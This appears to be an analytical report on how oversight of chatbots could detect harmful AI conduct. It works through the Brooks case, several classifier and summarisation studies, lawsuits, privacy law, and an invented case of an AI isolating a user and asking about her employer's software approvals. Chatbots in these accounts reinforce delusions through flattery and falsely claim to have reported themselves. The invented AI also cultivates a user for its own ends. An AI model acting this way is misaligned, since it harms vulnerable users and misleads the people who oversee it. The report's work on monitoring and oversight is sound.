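"In January the user spent 40 minutes a day on ChatGPT, mostly on work. By June it was 80 minutes, mostly after midnight. In April ChatGPT told her that the other singers in her choir didn't seem to value her, and in May she left the choir."

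The last sentence would make a reviewer want to read April's transcript, rather than just see a woman who had lost interest in singing. The transcript might show that she made the remark about the singers first and ChatGPT agreed, or that the idea was ChatGPT's.

A company also has less reason to write this note than one about suicide. It often hopes for long daily use, and a dated list of its chatbot's discouraging remarks would help anyone suing it. An outside body might have to set the criteria, or at least check a sample of the notes.

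A safety summary goes into the input of the model that is talking to the user, which makes sense in an emergency because ChatGPT has to answer within seconds. But a note on dependence would let that model identify the users who rely on it most and the people they no longer see. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model trained on user approval used descriptions of this kind to pick out susceptible people and encourage their drug use. It would be safer to send the full note to a monitor and give ChatGPT only a general instruction, such as to encourage the user to spend time with other people.

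## Machine reading of whole chat histories

A note on how someone came to depend on a chatbot would have to draw on months of conversation, because the relationship builds up over thousands of messages and any one of them may look harmless. Short records appeal to monitors because a transcript of that length seems unreadable, but a language model can read it quickly. Researchers have now used models this way on some of the chats that went most badly wrong.

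### Allan Brooks and a million words

According to Michigan Public (2026), Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had asked ChatGPT everyday questions for a couple of years, such as whether his dog would die from eating shepherd's pie. In May 2025 a question about pi led to a discussion of mathematics and reality, and Brooks then spent about three weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a world-changing discovery. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a republished New York Times investigation, reports a chat record of more than 3,000 pages. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote over a million, about 92% of the text.

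Brooks later sued OpenAI. The events below come from Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* and are allegations, although it reproduces some of the messages:

- Brooks remarked that current mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful, and later named his theory "chronoarithmics".
- Within a week ChatGPT urged him to take out a paid subscription so that they could work "almost like lab partners". He did.
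- By 13 May it had told him that the theory could break standard encryption. He asked whether it was stuck in a role play, and it said no.
- On 19 May he wrote that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied that he was neither manic nor delusional, and that he didn't need his brother to believe him.
- It helped him write warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others. When nobody answered, it told him that a security agency was probably watching him.
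- Brooks finally asked Google's Gemini, which put the chance that the discoveries were real at close to zero. He confronted ChatGPT, and after some resistance it admitted that it had reinforced a false story.

According to the complaint, he used ChatGPT for over 300 hours in 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day. The complaint also says that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and that it reassured him each time.

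Brooks's lawyers blame memory as well as flattery, but they offer little evidence about memory. They quote no stored entry, and their list of what memory held about him is nearly the same as the one in the Raine complaint. At one point they define memory as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data, which is a different phenomenon.

A hypothetical memory entry for Brooks might read, "User is developing a theory called chronoarithmics and has warned security agencies about it." This would be accurate but would omit that ChatGPT had named the theory and helped write the warnings, so a monitor would probably take him for an eccentric pursuing a hobby.

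### Adler's classifiers

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the Brooks chats in full. For part of his analysis, he used classifiers that score a chatbot's replies for behaviour likely to reinforce delusions. Futurism reports that OpenAI had developed these classifiers with MIT and released them publicly.

Brooks's lawyers reproduce Adler's chart for one conversation, "Chronoarithmic Time Travel", which has more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The classifiers flagged 90.9% of those messages for affirming the user's uniqueness, 85.9% for unwavering agreement, 83.2% for over-validation and 81.8% for constant positivity. Futurism applies the figures to ChatGPT's messages to Brooks in general, but Adler's caption says that the rate varied between conversations. The chart also doesn't compare these rates with those in ordinary chats. A cheerful chatbot might score high for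 constant positivity with anyone, so the 90.9% for uniqueness is probably more informative.

All four categories describe ChatGPT's behavior. A user profile could record that Brooks believed he had a special role, but only ChatGPT's replies show how often it told him so.

Nolan (2025) describes a second finding in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. Once Brooks had recognised the delusion, ChatGPT repeatedly claimed to have reported the conversation to OpenAI and marked it for human review as a severe incident. It could do neither. Adler found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether the chatbot had gained these abilities, and the company confirmed that it had not. Nothing in the transcript disproves the claims, so a program reading only the chat could miss that they were false. The program would also need OpenAI's own log of reports.

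Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the over-validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Brooks had also written to OpenAI's support staff and offered them full transcripts. Most of the replies were generic or missed the point, and some advised him on personalisation settings. OpenAI said in response to Adler's findings that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot treats people in distress.

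### Summaries of summaries

A classifier reduces each message to a score, which doesn't explain what happened between two parties over three weeks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published in February 2025 by Anthropic safeguards researchers Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a method that preserves more of that information. They wanted to catch misuse in which each step looks innocent on its own. For example, a user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

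Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be one user's interactions, each a prompt with Claude's response. A model first summarises each of them and then summarises the results:

$$s_i = S(x_i), \qquad u = R(s_1, \dots, s_n).$$

The first step can condense hundreds of thousands of tokens into a summary of a few hundred, which covers what the user wanted, any real-world outcome and details such as the language. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one context window. The second step produces a report on the user's overall pattern, with an analysis of possible harms, a severity rating and citations to typical interactions. Reviewers start with the report. If it looks worrying, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

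The first level of summarisation loses wording and tone. If ChatGPT once tells a woman that the other singers in her choir don't value her, a summary of that chat might mention only the cover letter she had asked for. If ChatGPT makes similar remarks in ten chats and every summary omits them, $R$ cannot recognise the pattern. The summariser therefore has to be set up in advance to record such remarks. Sumers and colleagues found that their system could flag some harms nobody had listed, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, but those are alarming even in isolation.

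The second level covers several conversations together, which no message classifier does. But it loses more detail, and its claims are further from the evidence. The citations partly make up for this by letting a reviewer go back to the original text, as the fourth test for an audit trail requires.

Staff judged 96% of the first-level summaries accurate enough to determine harm, and 98% complete enough. If a report drew on 300 summaries, about 12 would therefore not be accurate enough. Sumers and colleagues say the second-level reports were highly reliable but give no figure, and acknowledge that the quality of these reports is harder to measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the summaries, so current models may do better.

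Anthropic built the system to catch users who misuse Claude. To monitor Claude's own conduct, the first summariser would also have to record what Claude suggested. The summaries would be more independent if another company's model wrote them.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has also looked for chats in which Claude might lead people astray. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals somebody's true values, so the study mostly rates the potential for these harms. It had four stages:

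1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of harm. It also rated four risk factors: vulnerability, attachment, dependence and treating the AI as an authority.
3. Opus described the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone directly.

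About 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for distorted beliefs, and about one in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle involved potential harm of at least moderate severity, compared with under 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief.

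Some of the patterns resemble Burkett's development phase, in which the officer becomes a confidant. Users told Claude that it was the only one who understood them, or dismissed therapy and family as inadequate. Others asked it what to say to a partner, sent the answer word for word, and came back for the next message. In most of the conversations with distorted beliefs, the user sought validation and built on it when Claude gave it, so these patterns don't suggest that Claude had a plan.

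In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, a limitation they acknowledge, so their study could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. Someone who checked with Claude out of habit in July and could hardly function without it by December would appear, at most, as two unrelated data points. Anthropic's hierarchical summaries can follow one user, but the 2025 account describes using them against spam and similar abuse. If Anthropic applied the study's dependence ratings to each user's summaries in date order, the result would be close to a note on growing dependence.

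Over 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, so the rest never reached the second stage.

### Complete logs from 19 people

The closest match to the Brooks transcript is a collection of chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) received many of the logs through the Human Line Project, the support network to which Brooks belongs, and describe them in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The sample can't be used to estimate how common such cases are, because everyone in it reported harm.

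The researchers defined 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check each message along with the three before it. Chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they implied they were sentient. Conversations lasted about twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. This doesn't establish that romance kept people chatting, since the most attached users may have written more romantic messages and more messages overall.

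When Moore and colleagues checked 560 of Gemini's decisions, it matched the human majority in 77.9%. Its accuracy varied widely by category. It was right about 69 of the 81 messages it marked as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 it marked as violent. For these two categories, the researchers read in full only the messages Gemini had marked, so they can't say how many it missed.

Gemini did worst at identifying when chatbots misrepresent their abilities. Its agreement with people there was 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ChatGPT's false claim to have reported itself belongs in this category. People agreed with each other at only 0.45, so a better model would not remove all the disagreement. Moore and colleagues recommend their tool only for broad statistics or for choosing what a person should read.

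### Who kept the delusions going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to study how delusions persisted. Their model estimates $P_k$, the probability that message $k$ endorses a delusion. For a message from the chatbot,

$$\log \frac{P_k}{1-P_k} = \alpha_C + \beta_{HC}\, z_{HC,k} + \beta_{CC}\, z_{CC,k}.$$

Here $\alpha_C$ is the chatbot's baseline, and $z_{HC,k}$ and $z_{CC,k}$ are the accumulated influence of earlier delusional messages from the user and the chatbot, respectively. Each new delusional message raises the relevant $z$, and its influence is then multiplied by $e^{-\lambda}$ each turn, so it halves every $\ln 2/\lambda$ turns. A matching equation covers the user's messages.

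| Influence of earlier delusional messages | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds of another one |
|---|---|---|
| User's on the chatbot | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot's on the user | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User's on the user | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot's on the chatbot | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

Users had the strongest immediate effect, but it faded within a turn or two. Over whole conversations, the largest influence was the chatbot's influence on itself. The chatbots wrote about two thirds of the messages that endorsed a delusion, 59,822 compared with the users' 27,677.

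The study shows what tended to follow what, but it doesn't establish cause. For example, a user's worsening illness could drive both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. Mehta and colleagues also did not model replies in which the chatbot refused or corrected the user.

If a chatbot mainly follows its own earlier replies, a very long chat can sustain a delusion without persistent memory. Adler suggests nudging users to start fresh chats, which would remove those replies from the model's input. Memory could undo some of the benefit by putting "User's chronoarithmic theory" back into the new chat, a phrase that records ChatGPT's invention as a fact about Brooks.

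### Cost, coverage and error

The Brooks transcript is roughly 1.5 million tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 73 hours to finish it. A model could read it once for under $5 at $3 per million tokens, the price that Respan, a software company, lists for Claude Sonnet. Applying the 28 codes would cost about $250 if each code takes its own pass, with three earlier messages for context, because the model would then read every message 56 times. The people in Dash and colleagues' study had about 32 saved memories each, and reading one person's would cost a fraction of a cent.

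| Method | Covers the AI's conduct | Follows one user over time | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading saved memories | No | Only in part | Mostly faithful to what users typed, but with large gaps |
| Adler's classifiers | Yes | Yes, if someone keeps the counts | No comparison with ordinary chats |
| Hierarchical summaries | Only if the summariser records it | Yes | 4% of first-level summaries not accurate enough |
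| Sharma and colleagues' ratings | Yes | No | Screening loses about a tenth of relevant chats |
| Moore and colleagues' codes | Yes | Yes, in donated logs | 22% of checked decisions wrong |

Errors also matter more when a program reads everyone's chats. In Mehta and colleagues' checks, 67% of the user messages the program labelled delusional were delusional, and it found 80% of all the delusional messages. If the checked messages had the same mix as the logs, it wrongly flagged about 7% of the messages that weren't delusional. At those error rates, if one in a thousand messages from ordinary users endorsed a delusion, only about one flag in 90 would be correct. Mehta and colleagues warn against using their program for screening or automated enforcement.

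Counting flags over a whole history helps distinguish scattered mistakes from a chat in which most messages are flagged. Cost still limits how many histories a company can read closely. Even ten cents per user would come to $90 million a week for ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, and there are also privacy objections. A company would need a cheaper first step to decide which histories to read. Brooks's 14 hours a day, for example, would have stood out in usage statistics without any program reading his messages.

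A compact record is therefore still useful, but mainly as a guide to the transcript. The most useful version would be a dated summary of what the user and the chatbot each said, written by software from the full chats and linked to the original messages. ChatGPT's memory profile is a poor substitute because it leaves out the chatbot's messages, which made up 92% of Brooks's transcript.

Even if reading whole chat histories cost nothing, OpenAI would still need its safety summaries during live conversations. It would also have to save the memory text used for each reply, because transcripts don't contain it.

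## Who may read the record

A program can flag a worrying account, but somebody then has to decide what to do about it. In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in April 2026, a plaintiff using the name Jane Doe says her former boyfriend stalked her with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's software allegedly flagged his account. OpenAI blocked it for dangerous activity and restored it the next day.

### An account flagged and restored

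Doe's law firm, Edelson PC, also represents Adam Raine's parents. Its *Complaint* (2026) describes a 53-year-old entrepreneur who used GPT-4o heavily for months and came to believe he had found a cure for sleep apnoea. Doe alleges that ChatGPT told him powerful forces were watching him and wrote dozens of reports about her in the style of a psychological assessment, including one that gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

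On 28 August 2025 OpenAI told the man it was deactivating his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company turned him down the same day after what it called a careful review. On 29 August it said it had deactivated the account incorrectly and apologised for the inconvenience.

Doe's complaint only partly supports her lawyers' claim, repeated in news reports, that a human reviewer restored the man's account even though it contained chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Doe knows the titles from a screenshot the man sent her around 25 September, nearly four weeks after OpenAI let him back in. Her lawyers also cite the titles as evidence that he got worse after regaining access, so the chats may not have existed at the time of the review. The emails they quote don't show whether a person or a program made the decision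 to restore the account. When Doe sued, she had no access to the chat logs and relied on what the man had sent her.

The titles are also ambiguous. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that the second title refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. The list of the man's files supports the guess, since it includes a paper on that subject. "Violence list expansion" could refer to a list of people he meant to hurt or of wrongs he thought others had done. A short memory entry can be just as hard to interpret, and in both cases the reviewer would have to open the chat.

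### What a reader needs besides the record

OpenAI soon received clearer warnings. In emails about his paid subscription, the man sent its Trust and Safety team a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name. The team advised him to check that he had logged into the right account. He replied that this was a matter of life or death and that he was writing 215 scientific papers, faster than he could read them.

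On 13 November Doe reported him herself, describing the reports and the stalking. The next day she received a reply from the general support address that called her report "extremely serious and troubling". She says she heard nothing more. By her account, he later had ChatGPT encode a death threat in base64 and sent it to her and her family. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

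Whoever answered those emails may have understood them but had no authority to close an account. Support staff at many companies can only reply or pass a message on. Allan Brooks also received mostly generic replies when he wrote to OpenAI about his delusion.

If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 1.2 million people a week whose chats show explicit signs of suicidal planning, the work would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 people working full time. Ten minutes would be enough to read a memory list or a safety summary, but only a small part of a long transcript.

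Even a reviewer with time and authority needs a rule for when to act. OpenAI applied one to the chats of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025 for violating its policies on violent content. It did not tell the police because it judged that the chats did not meet its threshold of an "imminent and credible" risk. She returned with a second account. In April 2026 Altman published a letter regretting that the company had not alerted the authorities.

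A lower threshold would send police to the homes of many people who were writing fiction or venting anger. But if reviewers can act only when danger is imminent, they have no way to respond to a slow change. Someone who grows more dependent on a chatbot every month might never meet the threshold.

### The dispute over the chat logs

A criminal court ordered the man's release on 8 April 2026 because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility. Doe's lawyers then asked OpenAI to permanently close his account, tell her if he tried to return, warn the police and any other targets, and give her his full chat logs. Futurism's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* quotes one of the lawyers saying that OpenAI could provide information about the man's "location and plans".

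OpenAI suspended the account and agreed to take steps against new ones. It refused the other requests, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), the company said it was reviewing the lawsuit and had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

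Doe's lawyers went to court to get the rest. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026) calls ChatGPT "a corrupt handler" for certain users, saying it learns what they need to hear and uses it to deepen their detachment from reality. The phrase recalls Burkett's case officer, but the lawyers attribute the behaviour to OpenAI's pursuit of engagement rather than to a plan of ChatGPT's own.

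On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's legal team copies of the logs by 17 April (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). As of early December, no outcome of the May hearing had been widely reported.

OpenAI had argued that barring the man from ChatGPT for every purpose would violate his right to free speech. Volokh shares some of this concern, because the man was not a party to the case and nobody heard his side. The same concern applies to his privacy. The order gave a sick man's conversations to lawyers for the woman he had allegedly threatened, and he had no chance to object. But her need was urgent, and disclosure only to her legal team exposes him much less than publication would.

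In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, a federal judge has gone further and opened the record to the public. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep Van Rootselaar's chat logs sealed. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, including of advice on making explosives and other weapons. The largely unredacted complaints are due to be made public on 8 December.

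Corley stressed that a central issue was how ChatGPT replied to a user who had called herself a minor with mental health problems. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites an earlier *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards.

Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act, a US law, restricts when providers may disclose users' electronic communications. If other courts agree, OpenAI will find it harder to withhold transcripts from people who sue it.

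### Readers whom users did not expect

In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over the kind of review that Doe and the Raines wanted more of. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled users about privacy and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. OpenAI does disclose that trained reviewers look at accounts its systems flag. The outcome may depend largely on whether the review went beyond those accounts and on what OpenAI had told users.

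The two complaints are compatible. A user can accept that someone will read her messages if she describes a plan to kill herself, and still object to a contractor reading her questions about a rash. But a company can't ask for consent when someone is in danger, since a stalker would refuse, so it has to explain beforehand what triggers a review, who does it and how much they see.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed against the company on 14 October. The states accuse OpenAI of failing to protect users from harms such as suicide and delusions, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. But to detect a child's growing dependence, OpenAI would have to keep months of information about that child.

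Users' conversations can also be handed over in lawsuits that have nothing to do with them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs to news organisations suing it over copyright. Removing names helps, but a long conversation about someone's job, town and divorce may still identify them.

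### Whether a short record costs less privacy

When a reviewer starts with a short note instead of the transcript, most of what the user typed stays unread, including what she wrote about her sister's marriage or a colleague's illness. If the note raises no concern, nobody needs to open the chats.

But a short record also makes snooping easier. Reading Brooks's transcript would take about 73 hours, which would discourage most people who had no good reason to read it. The participants in Dash and colleagues' study had about 32 saved memories each. If an entry averages 20 words, someone could read the lists of more than 20 people in an hour. A dishonest employee, a hacker or an abusive partner with the password could quickly find what a person fears, because the software has already picked it out of the conversations.

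The privacy audit by Jarin and colleagues gives an idea of how much such a store can hold. They tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and Replika, using the same two fictional people and their attributes. They looked at the memory list, asked each chatbot what it remembered in general, and then asked about each attribute. The first two columns below show the results after they deleted the chats but kept the memory. The last column shows the results when they deleted both, waited 48 hours and asked again.

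| Chatbot | Attributes in the visible list | Attributes found by any of the three methods | Direct questions that still revealed the attribute after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 80.7% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | about 59% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 0% | 39.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 33.7% | 0% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 31.3% | 0.6% |

On average, the list showed about 21% of the attributes, while the three methods together found 49%, so users could see less than half of what the chatbots could reveal. Claude came closest to showing everything. The tests took place before Anthropic introduced its editable topic files in August 2026.

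The deletion results are worrying but call for some caution. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to complete most deletions, so some of what ChatGPT revealed after 48 hours might have disappeared later. ChatGPT may also have guessed some details correctly, although Jarin and colleagues chose unusual values to make this less likely. Even so, it revealed a history of ulcerative colitis and drug use after the researchers followed the steps for deleting everything.

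Asking a chatbot what it has stored is an unreliable way to find out. Copilot denied storing a birth date when Jarin and colleagues asked for it directly, then disclosed it in response to another kind of prompt. Requests to carry out a task sometimes revealed information about self-harm that direct questions had not.

Information stored in memory can also reach people outside the company. As a proof of concept, Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails to a third party, using prompts meant to draw out stored information. Gemini disclosed the targeted attribute in 31.9% of cases, and 71% of the attributes leaked at least once, including a miscarriage and an estrangement from family after coming out as gay.

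These were general-purpose memories, which collect whatever might be useful. A record written for oversight could hold much less. A weekly count of flagged messages reveals only that something is wrong, and a safety summary covers only a few subjects and expires. A reviewer could start with the count, read the summary if the count rises, and open the transcript only for a stated reason that the system logs. Each step exposes more about a user, but it affects fewer users and fewer readers see the information.

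That would protect users better than letting reviewers browse memory profiles, but it would not help someone like Doe. The man's profile might have stored his accusations against her as background about his life, and she could not have seen or corrected it.

### What the law lets people see

Three laws apply directly to chatbot memory or to the companies that keep it, but none requires anyone to review what a chatbot has stored.

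| Law | Who can see what |
|---|---|
| European Union, GDPR, Article 15 | People can get a copy of the personal data a company holds about them |
| New York, General Business Law, Article 47 | Users must be told that they are not talking to a human; nobody gains access to stored information |
| California, SB 243 | The public can read a company's suicide-prevention protocol, and a state office will receive yearly counts of crisis referrals |

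The European right is the broadest. Besides providing a copy of the data, a company must explain why it uses the data, who receives it, how long it expects to keep it and, if the person did not supply it, where it came from. The company normally has a month to answer. The donors in Dash and colleagues' study used this right.

The right also covers what others have written about a person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a synthesised memory profile and a safety summary should also count as personal data, although OpenAI shows users neither in full. A company may withhold material if disclosing it would harm other people's rights, and national laws can add exceptions, for instance to protect criminal investigations. OpenAI might rely on such an exception to withhold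 a note about planned violence.

Two rulings from 2023 bear on the complaint about outside reviewers. In *Österreichische Post*, the court held that people can generally demand the names of the actual recipients of their data, not just a category such as "service providers". In *Pankki S*, a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The court gave him a right to know when and why they had looked, but not normally their names. A ChatGPT user in Europe could therefore ask which contractors had received her chats, and when and why OpenAI's staff had opened them.

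If Doe lived in Europe, she could also request the reports about herself, since they are her personal data even though another user commissioned them. OpenAI would have to weigh the man's rights before answering, and she could not use the request to obtain plans that didn't concern her. The GDPR would help bereaved parents less, because it does not cover the dead and leaves their data to national law.

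None of this obliges a company to keep anything. If OpenAI has overwritten last October's profile, a request this December can't recover it. The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to apply those limits, and the rights of access and deletion, to memory, and to encourage systems in which memory is off until the user turns it on. These measures would reduce the privacy risks they found but leave less for a later reviewer to read.

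New York's law, in force since November 2025, makes memory part of the definition of an AI companion. A system qualifies only if it retains information from earlier sessions to personalise the relationship, asks emotional questions unprompted, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A company might therefore escape the law by turning memory off. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is one.

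Operators covered by the New York law must have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services. They must also remind users at least every three hours of continuous conversation that the companion isn't human. A classifier that scores one message at a time might satisfy the duty to detect, even though such a classifier apparently missed the meaning of Adam Raine's last photograph. The law thus regulates chatbots partly because they have memory, but it doesn't require anyone to use that memory to spot danger.

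California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, but does not mention memory. Companies must publish their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued, without identifying any user. Leaving out identities protects privacy, but a high count could make a failing safeguard look effective, as the many referrals in Adam Raine's chats might have done.

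SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for damages. They could then ask a court for the transcripts, as Doe did. Adam's Law will add requirements for alerting parents. Parents can learn from an alert that something is wrong while their child is still talking to the chatbot, whereas a lawsuit usually gives access to the record only after someone has been harmed.

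## One hypothetical relationship as each record would show it

A reviewer with the right to see a user's data still has to decide which record to open first. Suppose the user is Nina, who is 44 and does the accounts for a company that makes power grid equipment. Nina is invented, and so are the entries and messages quoted in her case.

Nina's marriage is ending. For three weeks she asks a chatbot about budgets and solicitors, and gets used to talking to it at night. From the fourth week it discourages her from confiding in anyone else. It tells her that her sister, who still has dinner with Nina's husband, Paul, can't be fair to her, and that a counsellor would only make her relive everything. Nina stops phoning her sister and cancels the counsellor. In week 11 the chatbot asks her, as a small favour, to write to its developer and praise it. In week 13 it asks who approves new software at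 her office, and she tells it the person's name.

The sequence follows Burkett's steps for recruiting a source. The AI learns what Nina lacks, becomes her confidant, and then finds out how she responds to small requests.

### What each record would contain

By week 14, a list of saved memories might include these entries:

- "User separated from her husband, Paul, in March."
- "User does the accounts at a company that makes power-grid equipment."
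- "User finds evenings hard and likes to talk before bed."
- "User stopped confiding in her sister because her sister sides with Paul."
- "User wants to feel useful to somebody."

Nina said or agreed to all of this, and no entry mentions anything the AI did. The fourth entry is the most misleading. Nina had told the AI that she no longer phoned her sister and, on another night, that her sister still saw Paul. It was the AI that suggested the second was the reason for the first.

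A profile that software revises in the background might read: "Nina is rebuilding her life after a separation in spring 2026. She works in accounts in the energy sector, enjoys a quiet evening routine and prefers to make decisions without involving family." This version presents Nina's isolation as a preference. In week 3 the profile included the line "Nina talks to her sister most days," but the software dropped it once it was out of date, much as ChatGPT's memory changes a planned trip into a past one.

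There might be no safety summary, because OpenAI's safety summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. If Nina had written in week 2 that she sometimes wished she wouldn't wake up, the note might read, "In week 2 the user said she sometimes wished she would not wake up. She mentioned no plan." The note might have expired by week 14.

The chat titles could include "Budget for one", "Can't sleep again", "What to tell my sister", "Cancelling Thursday" and "A small favour". Their dates would show that Nina had started talking to the chatbot more often and later at night. The title "A small favour" wouldn't show who was asking whom.

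A reviewer could read in the transcript what the AI wrote in week 6, after her sister phoned: "She loves you, but she'll repeat it all to Paul. You can say anything here." In week 13 it wrote, "You told me in April that you wanted to be useful to somebody. You could be useful to me." The question about software came next.

| Record | Reveals the AI's conduct? | What a reviewer would probably conclude |
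|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | No | A lonely woman is going through a divorce |
| Revised profile | No | She is coping and likes her privacy |
| Safety summary | No | She may have been at risk in week 2 |
| Chat titles | Only as a hint | Something about a favour is worth opening |
| Transcript | Yes | The AI cut her off from other people, then began asking for things |

Even the transcript would not establish why the AI behaved this way. A sycophantic model might have disparaged the sister because Nina was angry with her. Sycophancy does not explain the question about software well, since Nina had shown no interest in the subject. A reviewer would want to know whether the AI had asked other users with useful jobs similar questions, but Nina's records could not show that.

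### Forty hours or four minutes

Suppose that Nina and the AI exchanged 600,000 words, or about 6,100 a day. At 250 words a minute, reading them takes

$$\frac{600{,}000}{250} = 2{,}400 \text{ minutes} = 40 \text{ hours}.$$

A reviewer could read a 900-word memory in 3.6 minutes. Reading one transcript would take a full working week, enough time to read the memories of more than 660 people.

Reading a random sample of the transcript would save time but might miss all the relevant messages. Suppose the discouragement and requests all appear in 30 of the AI's messages, scattered over the 14 weeks. In one hour a reviewer could read 15,000 words, or 2.5% of the text. The chance that a random 2.5% would include none of the 30 messages is $0.975^{30}$, or about 47%.

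If those messages average 50 words, they total 1,500 words and take six minutes to read. An index of the AI's most important messages would be almost as quick to read as the memory, and far more informative. But compiling it would require reading the other 598,500 words too, which a language model could do for about $2.40, at $3 per million tokens.

### Screening ten million users

A company would not know in advance that Nina's account was the one to read. Suppose that a chatbot has 10 million users and is cultivating 1,000 of them. A program checks every user's memory for signs such as growing reliance and the loss of other confidants. It catches 60% of the cultivated users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

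$$0.60 \times 1{,}000 = 600, \qquad 0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}000 = 99{,}990.$$

Only about one flagged account in 168 is a real case. A second program then reads the full transcripts of the flagged accounts. It recognises 95% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others:

$$0.95 \times 600 = 570, \qquad 0.005 \times 99{,}990 \approx 500.$$

Human reviewers would now have about 1,070 accounts to look at instead of 100,590, and slightly more than half of those are real cases. But the two programs have missed 430 of the 1,000 cultivated users. The memory check missed 400 of them, and the transcript reader rejected another 30.

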